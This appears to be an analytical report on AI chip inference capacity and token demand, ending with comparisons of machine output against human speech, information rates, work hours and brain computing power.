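Tests cover a few chips at a time, and the world's stock includes many that nobody has tested on current models. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, instead models every chip on the same workload. According to the news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, each request in this workload has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache, and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones.

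The model's inputs are arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips and support for low-precision numbers. From these it estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once, and the index expresses the result relative to a GB300:

> Index = requests served at once per chip ÷ requests served at once per GB300

A fleet's capacity is then the sum of each chip type's count multiplied by its index. The table compares the index with 8-bit arithmetic. The values for the H100 and the B300 server come from ratios that Nexithon Technologies reports.

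| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic, GB300 = 1 | Index, GB300 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| H200 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 1 | 0.53 |
| GB300 in a 72-chip rack | 1 | 1 |

A GB300 is rated at eight times the serving capacity of an H200, with only 2.5 times the arithmetic throughput. A much simpler calculation than Li's, using Kimi K2.6, shows where such a gap can come from. At 35 kilobytes per token, a 262,000-token cache takes 9.2 gigabytes. Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by the speed in tokens per second gives the amount of weights and caches it can read per token. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second and a GB300 reads 8.

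| For each chip | H200, server of 8 | GB300, rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weights | 62.5 GB | 7 GB |
| Can read per token, at 35 tokens per second | 137 GB | 229 GB |
| Requests served at that speed | 8.1 | 24 |
| Can read per token, at 70 tokens per second | 69 GB | 114 GB |
| Requests served at that speed | 0.7 | 12 |

The GB300 serves three times as many requests as the H200 at the lower speed and about 18 times as many at the higher one. At 70 tokens per second, reading the weights takes up nearly all of the H200's bandwidth, while each chip in the GB300 rack reads only a small share of them. The calculation assumes perfect efficiency and leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data, so the exact ratios mean little. But it explains why real tests disagree so much about how far one generation is ahead of another, since the ratio can be almost arbitrarily large when measured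 near the older chip's top speed.

The same reasoning explains the H200's threefold lead over the H100, even though the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed. With 62.5 gigabytes of weights on each chip, an H100 has 17.5 gigabytes left for caches and an H200 has 78.5. The difference would be much smaller for a model that fits easily on either chip. Nexithon Technologies reproduces a table from Amazon's cloud business, apparently for small and mid-size models, in which the H200's throughput is only about 9% higher than the H100's. The index therefore describes large models with long contexts and would be misleading for chips that run small ones.

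The index also does not account for immature software, which may partly explain why the GB300 reached only about half its modelled throughput on Kimi K3. This shortfall affects predictions of output more than comparisons between chips, because the older chips may fall short by even more. With the software available so far, the H200 trails the GB300 on Kimi K3 by far more than the eightfold gap in the index.

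### Growth in inference capacity

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines the index with chip sales and finds that the capacity of all chips sold grew 4.6-fold for agent work and 2.6-fold in 8-bit arithmetic between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Counting only FLOP/s therefore misses a large part of the growth in capacity for agent work, because the stock could do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

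Most of the difference comes from Blackwell. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's 8-bit arithmetic but 73% of its agent capacity, with 47% from the B300 and GB300 alone. Google's TPUv7 supplied another 14%. A unit of arithmetic on a Blackwell chip was therefore worth about 2.7 times as much for agents as a unit on the average other chip:

> (73% ÷ 50%) ÷ (27% ÷ 50%) ≈ 2.7

Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth is 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold. An error in the index could matter more. Suppose the B300 and GB300 really deliver half of their modelled capacity and every other chip delivers all of it. Few of them were in the stock in mid-2025, so the growth would be about:

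> 4.6 × (1 − 47% ÷ 2) ≈ 3.5

Even in this pessimistic case, agent capacity grows faster than arithmetic capacity. If all chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate doesn't change. The rate assumes a fixed workload, so it excludes gains from better software and more efficient models.

The gap between the growth rates of agent capacity and arithmetic capacity will probably narrow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the agent capacity of the whole stock grew 4.6-fold. The arithmetic capacity added by new chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the ratio between the two growth rates is already down to about 1.3 for new chips.

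The move from Hopper to Blackwell was also an unusually large step. Epoch AI models the next one, from the GB300 to the VR200 chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, as a gain of about 2.2 times per chip. If the VR200's 8-bit speed rises by more than that, counting FLOP/s could overstate the growth instead of understating it as Rubin chips take over.

NVIDIA advertises a much larger gain, up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX. That figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user, a speed at which the GB300 rack performs poorly. In SemiAnalysis' tests, the rack's cost per token was already about 18 times higher at 151 tokens per second than at 70. NVIDIA's claim may well be accurate for operators who need replies that fast, but most of the world's agent work can run more slowly, and the gain for that work should be much closer to Epoch AI's estimate.

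## How many tokens the world could produce and how many it does

### From one rack to the world

Epoch AI's rack figure of 400,000 output tokens per second leads to a world figure by simple multiplication. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold enough GB200 chips to fill about 27,000 racks and enough GB300 chips to fill another 21,000. Epoch AI estimates 20 billion tokens per second for the two types together, which implies about 440,000 for each GB300 rack:

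> GB200: 27,000 × 400,000 = 10.8 billion
>
> GB300: 21,000 × 440,000 ≈ 9.2 billion

That total assumes requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 25,000 tokens of input it falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million. Divided among everyone on Earth, these totals range from 150,000 tokens per person per month, about the length of a novel, to 7 million.

The calculation assumes that every chip sold is in a 72-chip rack and runs Kimi K2.6 day and night. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, using figures from earlier sections.

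| Assumption changed | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| None | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens of input | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens of input | 500 million |
| The larger Kimi K3 instead of K2.6 | at most about 8 billion |
| 100,000 to 200,000 tokens per second per rack, closer to the tests of spring 2026 | 5–10 billion |
| Only running chips that serve language models, less idle time (80% × 18%) | 3 billion |
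| All the world's AI chips instead of these two types | 30–50 billion |

The last row is a rough extension of Epoch AI's estimate. The two chip types make up about 40% of the world's supply by FLOP/s. If the other chips produced as many tokens per unit of arithmetic as these two, the total would be 50 billion. On agent work they seem to produce only about 1/2.7 as many, which lowers the total to about 30 billion.

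Token output depends on the choice of model even more than the table suggests. At the rates MLPerf measured on a GB200 rack, 48,000 racks would produce 0.7 billion tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B and 42 billion with gpt-oss 120B.

### What companies and governments report

Google publishes the broadest figures of any company. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, put its traffic at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026 (the 1.2 billion per second cited earlier), up from 480 trillion a year before and 9.7 trillion the year before that. About a quarter of the 2026 total came through Google's APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software call its models. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as Search. Google's own developers used 3 trillion tokens a day through their AI tools, or about 3% of the total, up from half a trillion a day in March.

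Newer figures cover only the APIs. Google's API processed 32 billion tokens per minute in the third quarter of 2026, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*, up from the 7 billion that Google (2025) reported a year earlier. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion per minute for its API in October 2025, and by March 2026 the company was reporting more than 15 billion. OpenAI's figures exclude ChatGPT, which had over 900 million weekly users, so its total traffic is probably much larger.

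China's National Data Administration reported national totals of 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, notes that no independent data were available to verify these figures. The official total for 2025 was 21.1 quadrillion, according to Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). That averages 58 trillion a day, which is plausible for a year that ended at 100 trillion.

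Two Chinese state research institutes give very different numbers for June 2026. IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿* (2026) reports that CAICT estimates about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times its December figure. CCID gives only "over 175 trillion". CAICT's December figure must have been about 130 trillion, already 30% above the National Data Administration's, so CAICT may count more services. CCID's number may also be only a lower bound.

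China's chips could handle either amount, so their capacity doesn't show which is correct. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 billion billion operations per second in June. Processing 500 trillion tokens a day with a model like Kimi K2.6 would take about a sixth of that, not counting the computation for attention or any inefficiency.

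OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, reports its traffic every week. It handled 25.7 trillion tokens in the week to May 10, 2026, according to 陳's *單週狂飆7.5%！全球AI大模型調用量連三週走漲*, and 252 trillion in the week of November 23 to 29, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026). Both figures cover only OpenRouter, though the news reports present them as global totals. By CAICT's count, China alone processed twice as many tokens in one day as OpenRouter did in that week of November.

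The next table converts these figures to tokens per second, with input and output combined.

| Traffic | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2025 to May 2026 | 180 million | 1.2 billion | 6.7× in a year |
| Google's APIs, third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 117 million | 533 million | 4.6× in a year |
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 to March 2026 | 100 million | 250 million | 2.5× in about five months |
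| China, CAICT's count, December 2025 to June 2026 | 1.5 billion | 5.8 billion | nearly 4× in six months |
| OpenRouter, May to November 2026 | 42 million | 417 million | 9.8× in 29 weeks |

OpenRouter's growth is the least representative of the five because customers who switch to it from another service increase its traffic but not the world total.

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the world processes 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. At CAICT's rate for June, China alone would process 45 quadrillion in a quarter. Either world traffic rose very quickly in the first half of 2026 or the two counts use different methods, and nothing published shows which.

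### What a token total contains

These totals mix tokens that take very different amounts of computing. Google's figure includes both requests to its largest models and short summaries in Search, which probably come from much smaller models. All the totals very likely include input as well as output, and a growing part of the input is the history that agents send back to the model at every step.

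Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that in August 2026 agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and people used 1.4 trillion, evidently per day. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached prompts, which are input already in the KV cache. The split between agents and people is approximate, because OpenRouter sorts its customers' accounts into agents, people and a mixed group using signals such as how often they call tools. The share of cached tokens is not unusual. A call center consultancy found that 96% of its own AI agents' input in September was old conversation.

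The agents' 7.3 trillion tokens can be converted into output in a few steps. Epoch AI's ratio for agentic coding is 25,000 tokens of input to 1,000 of output, so one token in 26 is output:

> Output: 7.3 trillion ÷ 26 ≈ 0.28 trillion
>
> Cached input: 7.3 trillion × 85% ≈ 6.2 trillion
>
> New input: 7.3 − 0.28 − 6.2 ≈ 0.8 trillion
>
> Output per second: 0.28 trillion ÷ 86,400 ≈ 3.2 million

A headline figure of 7.3 trillion tokens a day thus amounts to about 3 million output tokens per second. The least certain part of this estimate is the ratio of output tokens to all tokens. In SemiAnalysis' recorded coding sessions, the median request had one output token in 214, and at that ratio the result would be only 0.4 million per second.

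Prices roughly indicate how much work the chips do for each kind of token, though they also include profit. IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元：OpenAI 推出 GPT‑6 Astra Ultrafast 服务* (2026) lists prices for the fastest version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of $6 per million cached tokens, $60 per million new input tokens and $300 per million output tokens. If the agents on OpenRouter had paid those prices, output would have made up half of their bill despite being 4% of their tokens, and cached input 22% of the bill despite being 85% of the tokens. A total that counts all three kinds equally therefore mostly measures how much text the models reread.

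The headline token count also exaggerates growth. On OpenRouter, token use by agents rose 14-fold in about six months, while use by people rose 2.8-fold. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, attributes nearly all of the relative growth in token use to cached tokens. The amount of new text has therefore grown much more slowly than the headline count.

### Traffic compared with capacity

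Epoch AI compares Exponential View's 5 billion tokens per second directly with its own capacity estimates and concludes that Blackwell chips could serve all the world's traffic with a model like Kimi K2.6 if the requests were short or medium-length. But the capacity estimates are for output tokens only, while the 5 billion figure is for tokens processed, which would normally include input. Counting only the output tokens in the traffic makes it much smaller relative to capacity.

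The capacity figures also need adjusting, because most chips do something other than serve language models. A more realistic estimate for short requests adds half as much again for other chips, then allows for chips not yet installed, for the 18% that serve models after idle time, and for racks that reach only a quarter to a half of Epoch AI's rate:

> 20 billion × 1.5 × 80% × 18% × (25% to 50%) ≈ 1.1–2.2 billion

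The table does the same for longer requests. Each row assumes that all requests worldwide have the length shown, and the last column divides the 5 billion accordingly. All figures are in output tokens per second.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | All Blackwell chips, Epoch AI's estimate | Expected from all chips as actually used | Reported world traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.1–2.2 billion | 560 million |
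| 25,000 | 6 billion | 320–650 million | 195 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 27–54 million | 39 million |

In the first two rows, the chips should be producing about two to four times as much text as the traffic figures show, which is fairly close for two estimates that share almost no inputs. Faster service than Epoch AI's 35 tokens per second per user would explain part of the gap. Models larger than Kimi K2.6 would also explain part of it, but smaller models would widen it.

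The overlap between the two estimates in the last row does not necessarily mean that a world of long agent sessions would already be using all available capacity, because Epoch AI's estimate assumes no caching. A rack can produce nearly four times as much when the whole input is cached, and the OpenRouter data suggest that most agent input is cached.

So the totals for early 2026 don't show that the world had run out of capacity. Individual companies could still run short, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20% to 30% of the running chips.

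### The argument that demand is outrunning supply

Epoch AI's case for a coming compute crunch is about growth. It estimates that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and request length. The token counts from Google and Exponential View have been growing about 10-fold. If both rates continue, demand roughly triples relative to capacity every year, and any surplus disappears quickly:

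> Years until demand reaches capacity = log(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log(demand growth ÷ capacity growth)

If demand takes up a third of usable capacity today and grows 10-fold a year, it reaches the limit in one year. At 7-fold growth, the rate in Google's own figures for the year to May 2026, it takes 18 months. At 4.6-fold, the recent growth of Google's APIs, it takes over three and a half years. The capacity of the world's chips for agent work also grew 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If that continued, demand growing at the same rate would never reach the limit.

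Traffic is a poor measure of demand, though. It can't exceed capacity, so during a shortage it understates what customers want. It can also overstate demand, because Google adds AI summaries to many searches whose users might not pay for them. As cached tokens make up more of the total, 10-fold growth in tokens requires much less than 10-fold growth in computing.

To get around this, Epoch AI also estimates demand from the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day at a 25-to-1 ratio. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens with Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily:

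> 14 million × 1 million = 14 trillion output tokens a day ≈ 160 million per second
>
> 14 million × 25 million = 350 trillion output tokens a day ≈ 4 billion per second

Epoch AI rounds this to a range of 200 million to 4 billion. The low end is believable, though Meta is not a typical employer. The high end is far-fetched as an estimate of demand at current prices because it treats a spending limit as typical spending. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 every working day, the total would cost over $1 trillion a year. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Pichai said in May that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year, which suggests that many customers exhaust their budgets long before they reach Apple's limit.

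### Rationing and prices

The best evidence of a shortage comes from the companies themselves. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reports more demand than it can serve, and that it cut usage limits at peak hours and rewarded customers for working at other times. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages and at least three botched attempts to free up capacity that made Claude Code perform worse, in one case for over a month.

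Google seems to have had the same problem in October 2026. Pichai described capacity for Google's new Gemini 4 Argon model as limited and said the company was working to add more for its cloud customers, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

OpenAI's recent changes are harder to interpret. From October 30 it halved the allowance for its Work and Codex agents on the $200 monthly plan, from 20 times that of the basic Plus plan to 10 times, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI запускает новый тарифный план за $500* (2026). A new $500 plan offers 25 times the Plus allowance, which is the same usage per dollar as the reduced $200 plan. OpenAI may have made the cut because it was short of chips or because it had decided its heaviest users were paying too little. It also gave existing subscribers $2,500 each in credits to use by the end of the year, which suggests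 it had some capacity to spare.

Epoch AI predicts that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models. In China, CAICT found that the average price of the models it tracks almost doubled, from 6.8 yuan in late 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, which it describes as a recovery after two years of price wars. The average may also have risen because newer models are larger and cost more to run. But DeepSeek cut the API price of V4 Pro to a quarter of its previous level, according to Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026).

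CAICT's speed measurements are evidence against a severe shortage of computing capacity in China. The average wait for a first token rose from 0.78 seconds in 2025 to 1.26 seconds in August 2026, which CAICT attributes to larger models, longer contexts and heavier use. But once replies began, their speed more than doubled, from 38 to 78 tokens per second in China and from 51 to 113 abroad. Operators severely short of capacity would serve more users at once and let each reply slow down. Better chips and software may have let providers serve more users and also speed up replies, but providers still chose to use some of the gain for speed.

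Xinhua also reports that China's computing facilities were 71.4% utilized in June. That is fairly high for services that need spare capacity at peak hours, but the figure covers all kinds of computing and may not reflect the utilization of AI chips.

Taken together, this is good evidence that Anthropic and Google were short of capacity for their best models in 2026, but much weaker evidence of a worldwide shortage.

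### Smaller models or a glut

Epoch AI itself suggests that a crunch might not hurt most users, because smaller models keep catching up with the previous year's best. Everyday work can move to these models, leaving the large ones for tasks that justify the price. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored close to what GPT-5 had achieved in August 2025 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and its output tokens cost 7.5 times less than those of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model in spring 2026.

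This move is already well advanced on OpenRouter. In the last full week of November, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 alone handled 100 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens. It and three other models labeled "Flash", a name developers give to their smaller and cheaper models, handled about 60%. These models' share may well be lower elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most.

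Companies that pay for the largest models have a strong incentive to switch to cheaper ones. Pichai claimed that a company using 1 trillion tokens a day could save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of its work to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google sells that model and so has an interest in the claim, but the saving works out to about $3.40 per million tokens moved, which is plausible given what large models cost.

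But cheaper models don't necessarily reduce the demand for chips. Epoch AI points out that they make new uses affordable, and an agent that costs a tenth as much may run more than ten times as often. OpenRouter's token total grew almost 10-fold while Flash models took over most of its traffic, so cheap models there seem to have added far more tokens than they replaced. It is unclear whether they also increased the total computing required, because each token took less.

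The opposite worry is that demand will slow just as the chips already on order arrive. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. Quarterly growth thus fell from 150% to 45%, possibly because the market for tools like Claude Code is becoming saturated. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter pace. Anthropic warns that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it.

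The shortage could equally have caused the slowdown, since Anthropic can't sell tokens that it has no chips to produce. Its third-quarter spending supports this explanation, because a company with weak demand would have little reason to spend $5.0 billion on short-term rentals at well above the usual price. That spending is little evidence of demand in 2027 or 2028, though. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips it ordered during the shortage will arrive whether or not customers still want that many tokens.

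## Measuring human cognitive output in comparable units

Comparing machine and human output requires a unit that applies to both. Researchers have used words or tokens, hours of work, and the brain's computing power. None of these measures thinking directly, and the choice of unit affects the answer far more than uncertainty about the number of chips does.

### Words spoken and written

The best data on how much language people produce come from speech. For a 2007 study, the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues gave 396 college students a portable recorder that switched on for short periods. The students were not told exactly when. Studies of this kind typically make five 30-second recordings an hour, which captures one minute in 24. On that schedule, 530 recorded words would imply about 12,700 spoken that day. The 2007 averages were 16,215 words a day for women and 15,669 for men.

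*Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with 2,197 other people, aged 10 to 94, from 22 earlier studies in four countries. Women spoke an average of 13,349 words a day and men 11,950. Individual estimates ranged from under 100 to over 120,000. The top of that range is hard to believe, because 120,000 words would take more than 12 hours of nonstop talking at 160 words per minute, which *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites as a comfortable pace for narration. Extrapolating from short samples probably exaggerates the extremes but should have little effect on the average.

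The average may be falling. In *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), Mehl puts the average for the newer studies at about 12,700 words and says it fell by 338 words a year between 2005 and 2019. The 12,700 figure is the average over the whole period, though Mehl treats it as the level reached by 2019. If the average had fallen by 338 words a year from 16,000 in 2005, it would have reached about 11,300 by 2019.

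If all 8 billion people spoke 12,700 words a day, the total would be:

> 12,700 × 8 billion ≈ 102 trillion words a day
>
> 102 trillion × 4/3 tokens per word ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.6 billion tokens per second

At 11,300 spoken words per person per day, 8 billion people produce about 1.4 billion tokens per second, and at 16,000 words they produce about 2 billion. The bigger problem is that the estimate applies word counts from Western samples, mostly from the United States, to all 8 billion people, including infants. Words are also a poor unit for comparing languages, since some languages express in one word what English expresses in several.

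Writing is harder to add because the available figures are speeds, not daily amounts. Zheng and Meister give 120 words per minute for an advanced typist copying a text. If each of the world's 3.6 billion workers typed at that speed for an hour a day, which is surely far too high an estimate, they would add 400 million tokens per second. That is about a quarter of the total for speech, so people's output of language is mostly spoken.

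Human speech and writing correspond to a model's output, and reading corresponds to its input. People read faster than they speak or write. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a reading speed of 238 words per minute for non-fiction, or about 19,000 tokens an hour.

The main weakness of this measure is that it weights all words equally. Much of the human total is small talk, and a remark to a cashier counts as much as a line of a court judgment. The measure also leaves out thinking that people don't put into words.

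### Whether thought can be counted in tokens

In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to include thinking. Its analysts wanted the number of tokens a worker "processes" in a day of reading, thinking and writing. They didn't add the three activities together, but assumed one thinking speed of about 380 words per minute for the whole working day:

> 380 words × 480 minutes × 4/3 ≈ 240,000 tokens

That is 14 times what an average person says in a day. At that rate, the world's 3.6 billion workers would produce about 860 trillion tokens per working day, or 10 billion per second averaged over 24 hours.

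The figure of 380 words per minute is 60% faster than people read. Using reading speed instead would lower the estimate to about 150,000 tokens a day, a small change by the standards of this subject. It is much less clear whether thinking can be measured in words at all.

Some thinking seems to happen in words. Xie and Alanwar describe recordings from inside the brain that show silent reading activating areas that respond to voices. But they also cite research in which adults who report little inner speech do worse at judging rhymes and holding words in memory, yet do as well as other people on other tasks. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language to brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and work out what others are thinking. Understanding computer code also relies little or not at all on the brain's language system, although programming is the work that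 researchers most often use to compare people with AI.

This is strong evidence for treating 240,000 tokens as a conversion rate that depends on the task, rather than as a measurement of thought. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, for which GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

### Ten bits per second

Information theory offers a way to measure mental work that doesn't depend on words. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, and typing is their main example. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit:

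> 2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

A person's information rate on a task can be calculated from the number of possible outcomes and the time taken. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 positions, so a competitor who memorises one before solving it blindfolded takes in 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The rate is 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 7 for Tetris, 10 for the video game StarCraft and 18 for memorising a deck of cards.

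*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines human cognitive output as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can eliminate per second. Which key a person hits therefore counts, but how hard they hit it doesn't. The eyes and other senses take in about a billion bits per second, but almost none of that affects what the person does.

The estimates vary more than a single round number can show. Zheng and Meister's table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. The speech figure is probably too high because it includes little adjustment for context. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word was, given the preceding conversation, and found an average of 13 bits per second for conversational English.

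The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate, but Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The omission matters for comparisons with robots but hardly affects comparisons with models that write text.

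At 1 bit per character and four characters per token, a token carries about 4 bits, so 10 bits per second equals 2.5 tokens per second. For everyone on Earth, awake for 16 hours a day:

> 8 billion × 10 bits × 16/24 ≈ 53 billion bits per second ≈ 13 billion tokens per second

The same conversion provides a rough check on Epoch AI's figure. A worker who processes 240,000 tokens in eight hours would handle 33 bits per second. That is within the range for reading but more than three times Zheng and Meister's general rate. At their rate, the worker would process 72,000 tokens a day.

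Bits have a serious drawback as a measure of cognitive output because they count only the choice a person makes and not the work behind it. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second. Typing a shopping list would produce far more bits, though it takes less thought.

### Hours of work

Analysts can measure cognitive output in hours of human work without defining thinking. They time how long a person takes to do a task, then credit a model that completes the same task with that many hours. Most such comparisons rely on tests in which METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives people and models the same software tasks.

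Epoch AI used these tests for a second estimate of the tokens in a day's work. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so a day's work would take:

> 8 hours × 100,000 to 1 million = 800,000 to 8 million tokens

That is 3 to 33 times the 240,000 tokens estimated from thinking speed. A measured token count is better evidence than an assumed thinking speed, but it applies only to software tasks and to one model from 2025.

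An estimate also depends on which tokens it counts. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed quotes figures from RE-Bench, a test in which AI agents work on research engineering problems. The agents averaged 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per eight-hour run. Counting input as well as output therefore makes the estimate for a day's work almost 60 times as large.

caseymilkweed converts hours of work into chip time by way of prices. About $80 of model use replaced roughly 13 hours of human work, or $6 per hour, which was about half the cost of renting an H100 for an hour. So half an hour on an H100 would equal one hour of expert work. This treats the price of a model's tokens as if all of it paid for chips, although it also covers the developer's other costs and any profit. The result also applies only to tasks that models could already do, and it is out of date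 because prices have fallen so fast.

On the human side, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, provides the official numbers. According to UN News (2026), it expects 186 million people to be unemployed in 2026, or 4.9% of the labour force:

> 186 million ÷ 4.9% ≈ 3.8 billion people in the labour force
>
> 3.8 billion − 186 million ≈ 3.6 billion people with jobs

The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) forecast 53 million additional jobs in 2025, a 1.5% increase. These figures imply the same total, about 3.5 billion jobs before the increase and 3.6 billion after it.

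If each worker put in 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time job, humanity would do 7.2 trillion hours of paid work a year, with an average of about 820 million people at work at any moment. A machine can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, so one that works as fast as a person can do the work of about 4.4 full-time employees. caseymilkweed compares the hours of work that chips could do per hour with the total number of workers rather than the number at work at any moment. If the chips run nonstop, this understates the machines' share by a factor of about 4.4.

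Hours are a weak measure mainly because they depend on which tasks and people the analysts choose. A programmer who knows a project well may fix a fault in ten minutes that takes a newcomer two hours, so a model's fix could count as ten minutes of work or two hours. Tests also favour tasks with a clear end and a checkable answer, while many jobs consist largely of other kinds of work. The ILO's totals cover only people with jobs, so they leave out the thinking of students, retired people and parents at home.

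### Who counts as a knowledge worker

Most of the world's workers do jobs that a language model can't do, so comparisons often cover only "knowledge workers". The term has no official definition, and the ILO's categories only roughly match it. The next table shows the ILO's percentages applied to 3.6 billion workers, along with caseymilkweed's unsourced figure of 1 billion.

| Group | Share of workers | People |
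|---|---|---|
| caseymilkweed's "knowledge workers" | 28% | 1 billion |
| Jobs with medium or high exposure to generative AI | 23.8% | 860 million |
| Managers, professionals and technicians | 20.1% | 720 million |
| Professionals only | 10.4% | 370 million |
| Jobs with high exposure to generative AI | 7.5% | 270 million |

The largest group has almost four times as many people as the smallest. The ILO's "high-skill" occupations, which are managers, professionals and technicians, are probably the closest official match for cognitive work. But they include doctors, much of whose work is physical, and leave out office clerks, whom the ILO classes as medium-skill along with shop workers and machine operators.

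The exposure figures group jobs by how many of their tasks generative AI could automate. Jobs at different skill levels have high exposure, including general office clerks, accountants and software developers. About 65% of people in high-skill occupations have little or no exposure by this measure, but it dates from May 2025, and models have become much more capable since then.

A count of 720 million workers is reasonable for a total that includes desk work and excludes most manual labour, as long as the included occupations are listed with it. At 2,000 hours each, these workers put in about 1.4 trillion hours a year. Using Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens per worker per working day, they process 2 billion tokens per second, averaged over 24 hours. If their work took models as many tokens per human hour as METR's software tasks do, models running around the clock would need 7 billion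 to 67 billion tokens per second to do the same amount.

### The computing power of a brain

The remaining approach compares the computing power of brains and computers instead of their output. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the FLOP/s needed to do what a brain does.

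Carlsmith gives the most weight to the mechanistic method, which asks how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Most of the signalling passes through synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has very roughly 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each one receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If modelling each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations:

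> Low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 signals per second × 1 operation = 10^13 FLOP/s
>
> High: 10^15 synapses × 1 signal per second × 100 operations = 10^17 FLOP/s

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales the computation up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows everything the visual cortex does. The estimates from the visual cortex are weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low. Some estimates from the retina are higher, but Carlsmith considers them even weaker evidence.

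The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound. Landauer's principle gives the least energy that any device must spend to erase one bit, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most:

> 20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more than that many operations. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound. The last method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, estimates computing power from how much information moves around the brain.

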